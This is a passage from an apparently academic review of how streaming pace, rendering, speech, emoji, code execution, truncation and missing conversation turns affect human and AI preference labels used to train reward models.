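| Replays on compar:IA | Both answers start together | Gradual or nearly instant | Yes, for 265 texts | The gradual display wins far more often |
| Busy days on compar:IA | Both answers start together | Gradual, but slower or faster | No | No detectable gain for the slower answer |
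| Tan and colleagues | 2, 9 or 20 seconds | Same pace for everyone | No | Longer pauses seem more thoughtful |

A 300-token answer in the laboratory took 12 seconds to write out after a pause of 2, 9 or 20 seconds, for a total of 14, 21 or 32 seconds. On compar:IA, a visitor can't see which model started first. If a pause makes an answer seem more thoughtful, it should help both answers on the screen, and a vote between them would not reveal the effect.

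People may therefore give credit for a pause, dislike text that arrives in one block, and not care much whether the writing takes 20 or 40 seconds. The outcomes also differ, and a third of a point on a seven-point scale might not change many choices between two answers. Chen's team recommends an experiment that varies the pause and the gradual display separately.

### The pace of the text

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, changed only how the text appeared. Their 297 participants imagined that they were writing a story or working for a tourist agency, and clicked a button to get an AI continuation. The continuation appeared in normal order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or backwards or in random order at 600. The researchers paired texts and displays at random and predicted that ratings of quality would not differ.

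The scores differed slightly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average was 0.96 at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read. It was 0.89 at the slowest pace and 0.82 at the fastest, which is the closest to a replay. The two unusual orders scored below 0.7.

The gap between 600 and 6,000 words a minute is much smaller than the one on compar:IA. If two people's ratings were independent and roughly normal, with the averages and spreads in this study, the display at 600 words a minute would get the higher rating only about 55% of the time. Participants in this study rated one passage at a time, while compar:IA's visitors saw two displays side by side, and seeing the two together increased the penalty.

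Participants also described the display as if it were a property of the writing. Some said the random order had more creativity or added unexpected twists, though they had seen different texts in that display. As with the "incorrect" tag on compar:IA, they cited the content to explain a reaction that the display had influenced.

The size of each piece may matter as well as the pace. According to Chen's team, Jin and Gong reported in 2026 that people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word rather than line by line, because they felt more immersed. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

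Some developers want to vary the pace deliberately. Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, propose streaming difficult passages more slowly to free computing power for other users. They model reading speed as log-normal, so the slowest pace that keeps up with 95% of readers is

exp(μ + 1.64σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of reading speed. With a median of 250 words a minute and σ = 0.3, this is about 410 words a minute. The calculation assumes that text can never arrive too fast for the reader's comfort. Yet participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues found 6,000 words a minute less comfortable than 600, and several called it overwhelming.

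If adaptive pacing streams difficult writing more slowly, assigning texts to raters at random would not show whether they dislike the difficulty or the slow streaming. Random assignment also does not solve the problem of a small window cutting off long answers.

### Visible effort or easier reading

One explanation for the penalty is that people give credit for work they can see, and a replay seems to have taken none. Chen's team cites experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, published by Buell and Norton in 2011. Users valued the service more when they watched a display of the search than when they got identical results at once. The number of sites actually searched made no difference, and longer waits added no value when the display was shown. Similarly, participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) commonly took a chatbot's displayed thinking time as a sign of effort.

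The other explanation is that gradual text is easier to read. A reader can follow words that appear at a comfortable pace, but may skim a page that arrives all at once. Someone who skims an answer and misses a paragraph could sincerely call the answer incomplete. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the display that people found most comfortable was also rated highest for quality.

The compar:IA votes fit both explanations. The penalty was 48.1 points (standard error 6.4) when the two answers averaged more than 1,500 characters, and 19.1 points (10.0) when they averaged under 300. Ease of reading would predict a larger penalty for longer answers, because people need less help following short ones. But longer answers also give people more work to watch, and a direct test found no reliable trend with length.

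The two explanations have different consequences for a reward model. If easier reading is responsible, people voting on streamed answers may have taken in more of the text, which would make their votes better evidence about it. If visible effort is responsible, readers credit a streamed answer for work they only imagine. To test this, Chen's team proposes showing everyone the same answers on the same schedules, some gradual and some mostly in a final burst, and telling half of the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. A preference based on effort should weaken among the readers told this, while one based on easier reading should stay the same.

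## Identical text rendered in different ways

On compar:IA, a replayed answer and a streamed one usually looked the same once both had finished. But a renderer can make even the finished pages look different, although the dataset stores a single string for both.

### From symbols to a page

A renderer can mistake ordinary characters for formatting. Suppose a chatbot's whole response is this line:

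```
**Volume:** 2*3*4 = 24
```

Suppose a response contains the text `**Volume:** 2*3*4 = 24`. A plain-text window shows exactly those characters, so the double asterisks look untidy but the arithmetic is right. A renderer that follows the CommonMark standard puts "Volume:" in bold and treats the asterisks around the 3 as italics markers. The reader then sees "234 = 24" with a slanted 3, and may well mark the answer wrong.

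Mathematical notation isn't part of Markdown, though many websites add support for it, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *MDEval*, a test of how well language models format their answers. The code `\frac{3}{4}` appears as a fraction on a site with that support and as raw code elsewhere. Tables are also an addition to the CommonMark standard. A model writes a table as lines of text with vertical bars between the cells, and a renderer without table support runs those lines together into one paragraph of words, bars and hyphens.

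Sometimes the rendered version is a picture. The programmer Simon Willison made a tool that displays drawings embedded in Markdown files. One of his files appears as a circle with a slowly rotating ring in the tool and as a block of code on GitHub.

While an answer is streaming, the renderer has to work with an unfinished string. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025) points out that a single asterisk could begin a list item, italics or bold type. Some software reprocesses all the text received so far each time more arrives, so a reader may see two asterisks and a few ordinary words, which turn bold when the closing asterisks arrive. Other software waits until a symbol's meaning is clear before displaying it, though both methods can produce the same final page.

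Security software can have a more lasting effect. Chrome for Developers recommends checking a response for harmful code as it arrives and stopping the display as soon as the checker removes anything. The rater then sees only the beginning of a response that the dataset may store in full. The sample program checks the raw Markdown, so a harmless web programming lesson that quotes a script would probably stop the display too.

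These problems affect some chatbots more than others. *MDEval* shows GPT-4o-mini writing equations in mathematical code where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them in plain text, so a site that doesn't typeset mathematics would put GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage. More broadly, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify which commercial chatbot had written a response 73% of the time, even after everything except the formatting symbols was replaced with "xxx". If a site displays raw Markdown, a model that formats heavily will have more clutter on the screen than one that writes plain paragraphs, which is version confounding even if the site treats every string the same way.

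Rendering can also remove a difference between two strings. *'Our app supports Markdown' and other lies apps tell* (2025) compares headings with and without a blank line after them. Markdown software displays both the same way, but the blank line gives someone reading the plain text a visual pause. A rater could therefore prefer the string with the blank line on a site that shows plain text, and be unable to tell the two apart on a site that renders Markdown.

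### No direct test of raw against rendered Markdown

No published experiment appears to have shown raters the same Markdown responses both raw and rendered, so nobody knows how many votes the difference changes. Studies that add or remove formatting can't measure this because they change the text itself, and LMSYS's adjustment for headers, lists and bold type can't measure it either.

*MDEval* collected votes through a website where people compared two models' answers and could press a button to switch between the raw Markdown and the rendered page. Each row of its data contains only the task, the two models and the result, so we can't tell whether a voter had looked at the raw Markdown or never pressed the button. Recording the view would have separated these votes, although people who choose to look at raw Markdown may have different tastes from those who don't.

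Two other studies changed the rating page but kept the same kind of text. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained raters a more readable page on which they could highlight words. Agreement between raters fell from 0.59 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the task also changed, from choosing the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the top summaries as the rater liked, and the raters had six months' experience with the old page. In Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues' *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, five people rated a set of texts on one page and five others rated the same texts on a redesigned page. The second group chose the middle rating 33 times, compared with 59 for the first. The redesign included new labels for the rating scale,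 which could explain the difference, and five people per page are too few to measure a difference in preferences.

### The same words read and heard

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports a much better experiment, on speech. Developers of voice assistants often use text-to-speech software to convert datasets of written conversations to audio, assuming that data suited to reading is also suited to listening. The experiment tested that assumption.

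The researchers took 100 prompts, each with two responses, from the PRISM dataset of chatbot conversations. A quarter of the pairs came from the 10% of the dataset with the largest differences in length. One synthetic voice read all 200 responses, and the researchers checked the recordings for mispronunciations. They randomly assigned 106 people in the United States to read the responses or listen to them, and analysed the ratings of the 94 who passed an attention check.

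Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, then read or heard the two responses one after the other. Listeners had to play each recording to the end at least once. Participants rated each response from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Each participant judged up to 20 pairs, and each response received about nine ratings from readers and nine from listeners.

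For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues checked whether readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same response. The two groups agreed on 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

Listening didn't shift preferences in any overall direction. The researchers subtracted one response's rating from the other's in each pair, and the average difference varied by only 1.7 points between the two groups, which is well within chance. But this average isn't very informative, because the numbering of the responses seems to be arbitrary. A prompt where speech helped response 0 would cancel out a prompt where it helped response 1.

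The effect of listening on the rating difference varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points. A statistical model that let the effect vary by prompt fitted the ratings much better than one that assumed the same effect for every prompt (p < 0.001).

The largest change came from a request for an interesting fact about fish. One response gave three facts in some detail and the other gave one. Readers preferred the longer response, by 82 points to 48, but listeners preferred the shorter one, by 91 to 58. One listener complained that the user had asked for only one fact. In another pair, one response recommended something to watch and then continued with invented dialogue. Readers rated it about the same as the other response, but listeners gave it 34 and the other 75. Listeners couldn't skip the irrelevant text at the end, as readers could. The researchers chose these examples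 because the changes were among the biggest, so chance has probably exaggerated their size.

Speech also affected how people used the scale. When readers named a winner, their two ratings differed by a median of 34 points, compared with 20 for listeners. If a developer turned ratings into labels and counted any difference below 25 points as a tie, more than half of the listeners' choices would become ties, but fewer than half of the readers' would.

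### Changing the voice

The same text can also be spoken in different voices. Broukhim and colleagues had 48 new listeners rate 30 of the pairs in one of three other synthetic voices, after checking transcripts to make sure the words were the same. With two of the voices, the rating difference behind a choice was still about 12.6 points smaller than it was for readers. The third and most expressive voice closed about 61% of the gap between the original voice's figure and the readers'. Only 16 people heard that voice, and the change was too uncertain to rule out chance. The voice also spoke faster and came from different software, so expressiveness may not be the reason.

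In a second test, listeners heard the earlier conversation as well as the responses. The rating differences stayed small when one voice read both sides of the conversation, but were 12.9 points larger when the user and the chatbot had separate voices. A dataset that records only "audio" would therefore omit the number of voices, which affects ratings. These comparisons measure how far apart people rate two responses, so they don't show how often a new voice would reverse a choice.

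### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Readers and listeners would sometimes disagree even if they had the same preferences, because nine people give only a rough estimate of what everyone would prefer. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, where 1 means no noise.

Suppose first that these figures also described the difference between two responses. If the groups had identical preferences, the correlation between their rating differences would be √(0.81 × 0.74) ≈ 0.77. For normally distributed differences centred on zero, the chance that both groups pick the same winner is then

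1/2 + arcsin(0.77)/π ≈ 78%.

By this calculation, noise would account for about 22 of the 47 disagreements, and the change from text to speech for the rest.

But the reliabilities are for ratings of single responses. Raters might agree that both answers to an easy question deserve 90 and both answers to a hard one deserve 60, yet split evenly on which answer to each question is better. The ratings would then look reliable even though the choice of winner was mostly noise.

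Broukhim and colleagues measured that noise for 30 of the prompts by repeatedly splitting the raters in each group into random halves and comparing the winners each half chose. Two halves of the readers agreed 54% of the time, and two halves of the listeners agreed 56% of the time. On the same prompts, readers agreed 60% of the time with the listeners who had heard the earlier conversation in a single voice, so the disagreement between those two groups is not evidence that their preferences differ.

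Half a group gives a noisier result than a whole one. With an adjustment for this, two full groups with identical preferences should agree on about 59% of those 30 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about 43% to 63%, so noise could explain nearly all of the disagreement. The 59% estimate may be too low, because ratings of these 30 prompts were less reliable (0.66 for listeners and 0.45 for readers) than ratings of the full set. If noise were the only source of disagreement, the groups would probably agree on between 59% and 78% of all 100 prompts.

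The 53% figure therefore can't show that listening reversed nearly half of people's preferences. The variation in the effect between prompts is better evidence that speech matters, because the test for it accounts for how much people disagreed when they received responses in the same form.

Another clue comes from the 40 prompts that didn't make sense without the previous turn in the conversation. The winner changed between text and speech for 68% of them, compared with 35% of the prompts that could stand alone. Noise can push the rate of changed winners up towards 50% but not beyond it, and with 40 prompts, a result this far from 50% would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the researchers decided to divide the prompts this way after seeing the results.

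Broukhim and colleagues suggest that the medium may affect how much people care whether a response follows from the earlier conversation. The study's design is another possible explanation, because listeners had read the earlier conversation and had to compare it with a response they heard.

### Emoji on different phones

Emoji show, on a smaller scale, how the same character can look different. Unicode gives each emoji a number and a name, such as "grinning face", and each company draws its own picture. Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016), in *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"*, showed each of 304 Americans 15 pictures chosen at random from a set of popular face and person emoji as drawn by Apple, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and LG. Participants described each picture and rated its feeling from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive).

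The paper's title comes from how participants described the emoji "grinning face with smiling eyes". They called Google's version "blissfully happy" and Apple's "ready to fight". A chatbot that ended an apology with this emoji could seem friendly on one phone and hostile on another.

Even two people who saw the same picture disagreed 25% of the time on whether it was positive, neutral or negative. Of the participants who saw Microsoft's drawing of a laughing face with tightly closed eyes, 54% called it positive and 44% called it negative. Disagreement increased when people saw different companies' drawings, and only that increase is evidence that rendering had an effect.

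*Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, points out that such studies showed emoji without any surrounding text. In a chatbot's answer, the surrounding words might make the intended feeling clear. This work shows that rendering can change the apparent meaning of a character, but none of it asked people to choose between two responses, so it doesn't show how often rendering would change a vote.

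People who send emoji may not realize that they look different on other platforms. *What I See is What You Don't Get* (Miller Hillberg, Levonian and colleagues, 2018) studied how many people know this. *Data interference* (2025), which cites that study, reports that misunderstandings often arise because users are unaware of the differences. It adds that companies still draw some emoji differently, including the gender of a police officer or detective, and that there is little research on the effects. A dataset that stores only an emoji's Unicode number doesn't record which picture a rater saw.

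### Code as text or as a running program

When a response is code, one way to display it is to run the program. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a website where people ask two anonymous models for a program, try out both results and vote. In one of their examples, two models wrote code for a photo gallery. Both versions looked reasonable as text, but when the programs ran, one produced an attractive grid of pictures and the other's result was worse.

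The site waits until both programs are ready before displaying either, so that speed doesn't influence the votes. The researchers collected 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run. They argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. The votes don't show whether this is true, because no comparison group voted on the same code without seeing it run.

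The researchers did run that comparison with AI judges. They gave 15 models the conversations and code from the site, with and without the results of running the programs, such as error messages and screenshots. The models had to predict whether the human voter had preferred the first response, the second or neither. With the results included, 13 of the 15 models matched the human votes more often:

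| AI judge | Code only | Code and results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The strings were the same in both conditions, so these differences come from the display. At least 7.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's verdicts must have changed for its accuracy to rise by 7.5 percentage points. The proportion could be much higher, since some changes may have moved its verdict away from the human vote. Seeing the results helped it most with diagrams, where its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 76.5%. InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell by more than ten points. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that some models handle a mixture of text and images badly, so showing a rater more of what a response does won't necessarily improve the label.

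A running program can also have versions, because the same code may work on one computer and crash on another that lacks a package it needs. *BigCodeArena* logs the computing environment and the results, which would let a developer distinguish these cases. Users can also edit the code before they vote. If someone fixes a bug and votes for the repaired program, but the dataset stores the model's original code, the label is attached to text the voter didn't judge. In VanderWeele's terms, consistency itself would then fail.

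### What AI raters receive

AI raters usually read the markup that human raters see as formatting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives standard instructions for an AI judge, in which a program pastes the response into the prompt as a string. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise describes general-purpose judges as receiving the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a marking guide or a model answer. Where a person sees a bold word, the judge receives the word with two asterisks on each side. The judge receives a table as the same bars and hyphens whether a person sees it as a neat grid or a jumble.

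Human and AI preferences are hard to compare when people and AI judges see the same text in different forms. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Two people, one of them Soumik, saw the Markdown rendered and chose it 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53%. Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased towards Markdown.

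The judges compared the answers as text, so they presumably received headings and bold type as symbols, although the paper states that the people saw exactly what the judges saw. The gap could come from the type of rater, the display or both. Separating them would require some people to read the raw symbols and some AI judges to look at an image of the page. The human figure is also uncertain, since the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

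An AI judge can reasonably favour Markdown even when it sees only the raw symbols. It may have learned that chatbots normally render Markdown and that readers like the result. Its label would then predict how readers would respond to a page it hasn't seen. That prediction could be right for a website that renders the Markdown and wrong for an app that shows the asterisks.

A dataset that mixes labels from people and AI models therefore often mixes different displays of the responses too. Suppose half the labels for pairs like Soumik's came from people who chose Markdown 57% of the time, and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose it 97% of the time. The combined share would be 77%, which implies a reward advantage of about 1.2 for Markdown under the Bradley–Terry model, compared with 0.3 from only the human labels and 3.5 from only the AI labels. If the developer sends mostly technical questions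 to the AI judge, the reward model may also learn that formatting matters more in technical answers, even if people don't think so.

Recording whether each label came from a person or an AI model would let a developer analyse the two sets separately. The developer could infer from this record how a response was displayed only if all the human raters used the same renderer and all the AI raters received the same kind of input. Some AI judges now receive screenshots along with the text, as *BigCodeArena* shows.

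## Truncated responses and missing conversation

A rater and a reward model can also receive different amounts of the same response. Suppose a chatbot takes 900 tokens to explain how to replace a bicycle's brake cable. Its only mistake, at token 780, is telling the reader not to tighten the bolt that holds the cable. A rater reads to the end and rejects the response because of that mistake, but the reward model receives only the first 512 tokens. Training then lowers the score of those tokens, even though everything in them is correct.

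### Three places to lose text

Developers usually limit how many tokens a chatbot may write. If the limit here were 512, the explanation would stop mid-sentence, and the dataset would store the same unfinished string that the rater saw. The rater might well dislike it, but the dataset would show exactly where it ended.

The rating screen can also cut off a response. Suppose the page shows the first 512 tokens and puts the rest behind a "show more" button, which the rater doesn't press. She may choose the brake-cable explanation because the part she read was good. The reward model is then trained on all 900 tokens, with a response containing dangerous advice labelled as the preferred one. This is a simple case of the partial observation that Lang and colleagues analysed.

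The third cut comes during training, when software shortens the stored text to fit a length limit.

| Where the cut happens | Dataset stores | Rater sees | Reward model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Part | The same part | The same part |
| Rating screen | Everything | Part | Everything |
| Training | Everything | Everything | Part |

Only truncation on the rating screen creates a hidden version in the dataset. A log of whether the rater pressed the button to show the full response would show which version was displayed, though the rater might press it and still not read the rest. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds a record of reading to each preference label, including the rater's path through the prompt and responses and estimates of which words they focused on. In one comparison of answers about flavouring beef patties, the rater's attention settled on an odd remark about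 mayonnaise being used as a weapon, which appeared in the response they preferred.

### An error beyond the limit

Suppose the reward model initially gives the brake-cable opening and its rival the same score. The loss for the pair is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69, and training reduces it by lowering the opening's score and raising the rival's. Since the mistake isn't in the input, the model can fit the rejection only through features that are in the input, such as the numbered steps, the friendly tone or the lack of an ending.

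More labels don't solve this. Suppose the chatbot also writes a corrected copy that differs only around token 780. Raters choose the corrected copy over the rival 73% of the time and the faulty copy 27% of the time, which implies reward differences of 1 and −1. Both copies have the same first 512 tokens, so the reward model must give them the same score. If the copies are equally common, raters choose them over the rival 50% of the time overall, and the model gives both the same score as the rival. A chatbot trained on those scores gets no extra reward for correcting the mistake.

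Each label in this dataset is still the right potential outcome for the full text stored with it. But when training keeps only the first 512 tokens of that text, responses that share those tokens and differ later become versions of the same truncated response. A developer can fix this by raising the limit and retraining. If the rating screen cut the text off, retraining can't recover what the rater saw.

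Many labels don't depend on the ending. Lambert lists "prefix bias", the disproportionate influence of a response's beginning on the preference, among the known faults of preference data. A reward model that uses only openings can predict such labels well, but its overall accuracy may hide its poor performance on late errors. Suppose it is right for 75% of pairs where the opening decides the label and 50% of pairs where a late error does. If late errors decide 10% of pairs, its overall accuracy is 72.5%, only 2.5 points lower than if there were no late errors.

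Unfinished text causes a separate problem when developers use the reward model to train a chatbot. If the chatbot often hits its generation limit, the reward model must score answers unlike those it learned from, and Lambert warns that its scores become unpredictable. He recommends scoring an answer only at the token that marks its end and penalizing answers that hit the limit before producing that token.

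Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, followed this approach when they reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. Their chatbot could write up to 53 tokens, and a summary without an end marker got a fixed score of −1 because their reward-model training adjusts only the score at the end marker. For one finished summary, the reward model gave 0.65 at that marker but less than −4 at most of the earlier tokens the paper shows. A good summary could therefore get a very low score if the score was read a few words too early.

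### Length limits in training software

Many developers train on preference labels with software libraries, which handle long texts differently. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and one response together when training a reward model. If either response in a pair takes the total over the limit, the software discards the whole pair.

The same library offers direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. Its default limit is also 1,024 tokens, but here Hugging Face's software keeps only the start of a longer text.

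OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, a guide to another library, sets a limit of 8,192 tokens in its reward model example. According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, this limit also covers the prompt and response together, but that page doesn't specify what happens to longer pairs.

Suppose 300 tokens of conversation came before the brake-cable explanation, bringing the total to 1,200 tokens, and the rival response was short. With the default settings, TRL's reward-model software would discard the pair. Its DPO software would keep the first 724 tokens of the explanation and cut off the mistake at token 780. OpenRLHF's example setting would keep everything. The length limit in the settings file therefore determines whether the rater's label has any effect and whether that effect has anything to do with the mistake.

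Discarding the pair avoids training the reward model on a misleading label. But this removes every pair with at least one response over the limit, so the model has no labels for long responses. In the terms of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's proof, positivity fails for these responses, and the model can only score them by extrapolating from shorter text.

Cutting the pair can do more direct damage under DPO. As Huang and colleagues point out, the loss for an ordinary reward model applies only at the end marker, while DPO's applies to every token. DPO treats a response's reward as

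r(x,y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot being trained would write y, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Rejecting the shortened explanation therefore makes the chatbot less likely to write those 724 correct tokens, relative to the rival response.

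### Which end to cut

Developers who shorten long texts also have to choose which end to cut. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) compared three combinations of padding side and cutting side by training reward models based on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on a set of helpful and harmless conversations. With padding on the right, cutting from the left gave the best accuracy on every test set, while cutting from the right gave the worst accuracy of the three combinations on the helpful and harmless tests. The paper suggests that the best combination did well because it resembled the way LLaMA was trained.

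Another likely reason is that the response comes last. If the conversation alone fills the length limit, truncating from the right removes both responses and leaves two identical inputs. The reward model gives both the same score, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the model learns nothing from the label.

Cutting from the left protects the response but removes the start of the conversation. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes a compromise in which the software cuts the prompt from the left to 1,792 tokens (1,728 in the paper's list of settings), then cuts the response from the right to keep the total within 2,048. A prompt of 1,792 tokens leaves room for only 256 tokens of response.

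Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy at the start of a 2,500-token conversation and later asks what to take for an infection. Raters reject a response that recommends amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. The 1,792-token limit cuts the allergy from the reward model's input, so the model learns to give a common recommendation a low score.

In the Reddit summarization data, posts lost text from the end. Huang and colleagues limited each post, with its title and a few labels, to 512 tokens, and their software removed the last paragraph if the total was longer. One post about a disastrous romantic evening shrank from 519 tokens to 449. The missing paragraph described the writer's roommates coming home and hearing about his failure. If raters had read the whole post, they might have preferred a summary that mentioned the roommates, but that detail would appear invented when compared with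 the shortened post given to the reward model.

### "Yes, do that"

Earlier turns of the conversation can raise the same problem. If raters saw turns that the dataset drops, shortens or summarizes, the dataset may store different conversations as one prompt. If the dataset stores those turns in full in the prompt x, they are part of the recorded treatment, and the same response can win after one conversation and lose after another without violating consistency.

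Suppose a user asks "Should I go ahead?" and the chatbot replies "Yes, do that." In one conversation, the user had suggested clearing a slow drain with hot water. In another, the user had already poured in an acid drain cleaner and suggested adding bleach, which would release chlorine gas. The alternative response in both conversations is "No, wait."

Raters might choose "Yes, do that" 90% of the time in the first conversation and 5% in the second. If the first is four times as common and the dataset keeps only the last message, the recorded share is

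0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%.

The inferred reward difference is about 1 in favour of "Yes, do that". The separate differences are about 2.2 after the hot water and −2.9 after the bleach, but a reward model trained on the last message alone can't learn them. It learns to score "Yes, do that" higher in both situations, because too few of the people were about to add bleach to reverse the overall preference. If the dataset had kept the earlier turns, the reward model could have learned to distinguish the two situations from the same votes.

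Few conversations are this extreme, but the last message often leaves out something important. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered the final message of a conversation with and without the preceding turns. The two answers differed materially in an estimated 44.7% of pairs (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The recommendation or conclusion changed in 26.7% of pairs, and the model's decision to refuse or ask for clarification changed in 14.4%.

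On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 4, answers written with the full conversation averaged 3.80, compared with 3.31 for answers written without it. They scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%. Random variation between two attempts at an answer wouldn't be so one-sided. But the experiment compared different answers, so it doesn't measure how often the missing turns would change a rater's judgment of the same answer.

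### What the datasets keep

Raters using Anthropic's early interface had just held the conversation with the chatbot themselves, so they knew what came before, even if it had scrolled off the screen. A rater who judges stored conversations written by other people knows only what the page displays.

The main public datasets keep earlier turns. Anthropic's HH-RLHF stores two transcripts for each comparison, one ending in the preferred reply and one in the other. PRISM also stores the conversation history, so Broukhim and colleagues could show it to their readers and listeners. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's human preference dataset, the format in the company's guide *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* has a "context" field for the prompt and any previous turns. In the guide's example, a user asks for the capital of France and then for the capital of Germany, and the two responses answer only the second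 question.

A later step can still discard these turns. Arena's release of 55,000 human preferences stores prompts and responses as lists, which can hold several turns. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* includes sample code that converts this dataset but keeps only the first prompt, each model's first response, and the vote. This loses nothing if the conversation has one turn. But suppose a voter talks to two models for three turns and chooses the left one because the right one made a mistake in its third answer. After the conversion, the vote looks like a judgment of the first answers, which may have been equally good. The original release still has the later turns, so a developer could correct this by changing the code.

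When a comparison comes partway through a conversation, an earlier vote can affect what the rater sees. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the winning response stays in the conversation. If the vote is a tie, the response from the model already in use stays. Scale AI doesn't give outsiders the preference data, but in any dataset collected this way, a row for the second comparison would need to include the response that remained after the first.

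Developers can also turn each stage of a conversation into a separate training prompt, which Lambert says requires care to avoid biasing the data. The usual method leaves earlier turns in the input but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to write them.

A dataset can keep the text of a conversation without recording what was on the rater's screen. NVIDIA's format has fields for the context, the responses and their ranks, but none for how much of the context the rater saw. The columns that Huang and colleagues list for OpenAI's Reddit summaries contain the post, the two summaries, the models that wrote them, the rater's choice, a batch number and sometimes a note or a confidence rating. None records how much of the post appeared on the page.

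If the page changed between batches, the batch number might help show what the page displayed. The smallest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained predicted 77% of the choices in one batch but 51% in another. Batches can also differ in other ways, such as which models wrote the summaries, and Huang and colleagues found little documentation of the batches. Without more documentation, nobody can tell whether the display contributed to the gap.

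### Ratings with and without earlier turns

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, kept the responses the same and changed how much of the conversation raters saw. They took responses from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The raters were American crowd workers, who saw none, some or all of the earlier turns. Three workers judged whether each response was relevant to the request, and three judged how useful it was.

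Raters who saw no earlier turns rated more responses as relevant and as useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that these raters had no evidence against a response. For example, if the user asks for "something similar", almost any film could seem relevant to someone who hasn't read the original request.

The earlier turns also changed how much raters agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

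| Earlier turns shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Raters agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation. Agreement about usefulness didn't follow the same pattern, possibly because raters who saw the whole conversation had more to reconcile, including the user's direct feedback on the recommendation in the next message. High agreement would therefore be a poor reason to choose a display, since the raters who agreed most about usefulness had seen only part of what the user saw.

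In a second phase, the raters read text by GPT-4 in place of the earlier turns. They called the response relevant in 24 conversations (60%) when that text was a summary, and in 21 (52.5%) when it stated only what the user was looking for. This difference is too small to show that the two substitutes lead to different judgments. But using summaries can create a mismatch even when a dataset omits nothing. If the dataset stores the full conversation with labels from people who read only a summary, a reward model receives details that the raters never saw.

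Siro and colleagues also found that showing only the user's first message produced ratings similar to those from the whole conversation, with much less work for the raters. People in these conversations usually said early what kind of film they wanted. Software that cuts a long prompt from the left would remove the user's first message before the later ones.

These were ratings of single responses written by people, so they don't directly show how often missing turns would change a choice between two chatbot answers. Hiding earlier turns most helps an answer that conflicts with them, so it seems unlikely to raise every rating equally and leave the choices unchanged. Suppose a user says she has already seen *Alien*, and one response recommends it while the other recommends a film she hasn't seen. A rater who reads the earlier message has a clear reason to choose the second response, but a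 rater who doesn't may choose the better-known film. In the text-and-speech experiment, the winner also changed more often for prompts that depended on an earlier turn, although both listeners and readers had seen the conversation.

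## What a label needs in order to support a claim about the text

Suppose raters compare two answers about removing a wine stain. A sets out the steps in a table, B is a plain paragraph, and most raters prefer A. A developer who concludes that A is the better text, meaning the one people would rather receive, relies on four premises:

1. The stored text fixes what the rater saw.
2. Any remaining variation in the display was irrelevant to the label.
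3. Relevant variation was balanced, so A and B were equally likely to get each display.
4. Future users will see the same mix of displays as the raters did.

The developer also has to assume that the raters are typical of users, but that would be necessary even if every screen were identical.

The conclusion can survive without some of these premises. If the renderer varied but nobody's vote depended on it, the text didn't fix the display, yet the votes still show that people prefer A. Other failures leave a narrower conclusion:

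| What went wrong | What the votes still show |
|---|---|
| The display varied, but irrelevantly | People prefer A to B |
| The variation was relevant but balanced | People prefer A on average over the site's displays, though B may win in some of them |
| The variation was relevant and unbalanced | People prefer A as this site displayed it to B as this site displayed it |
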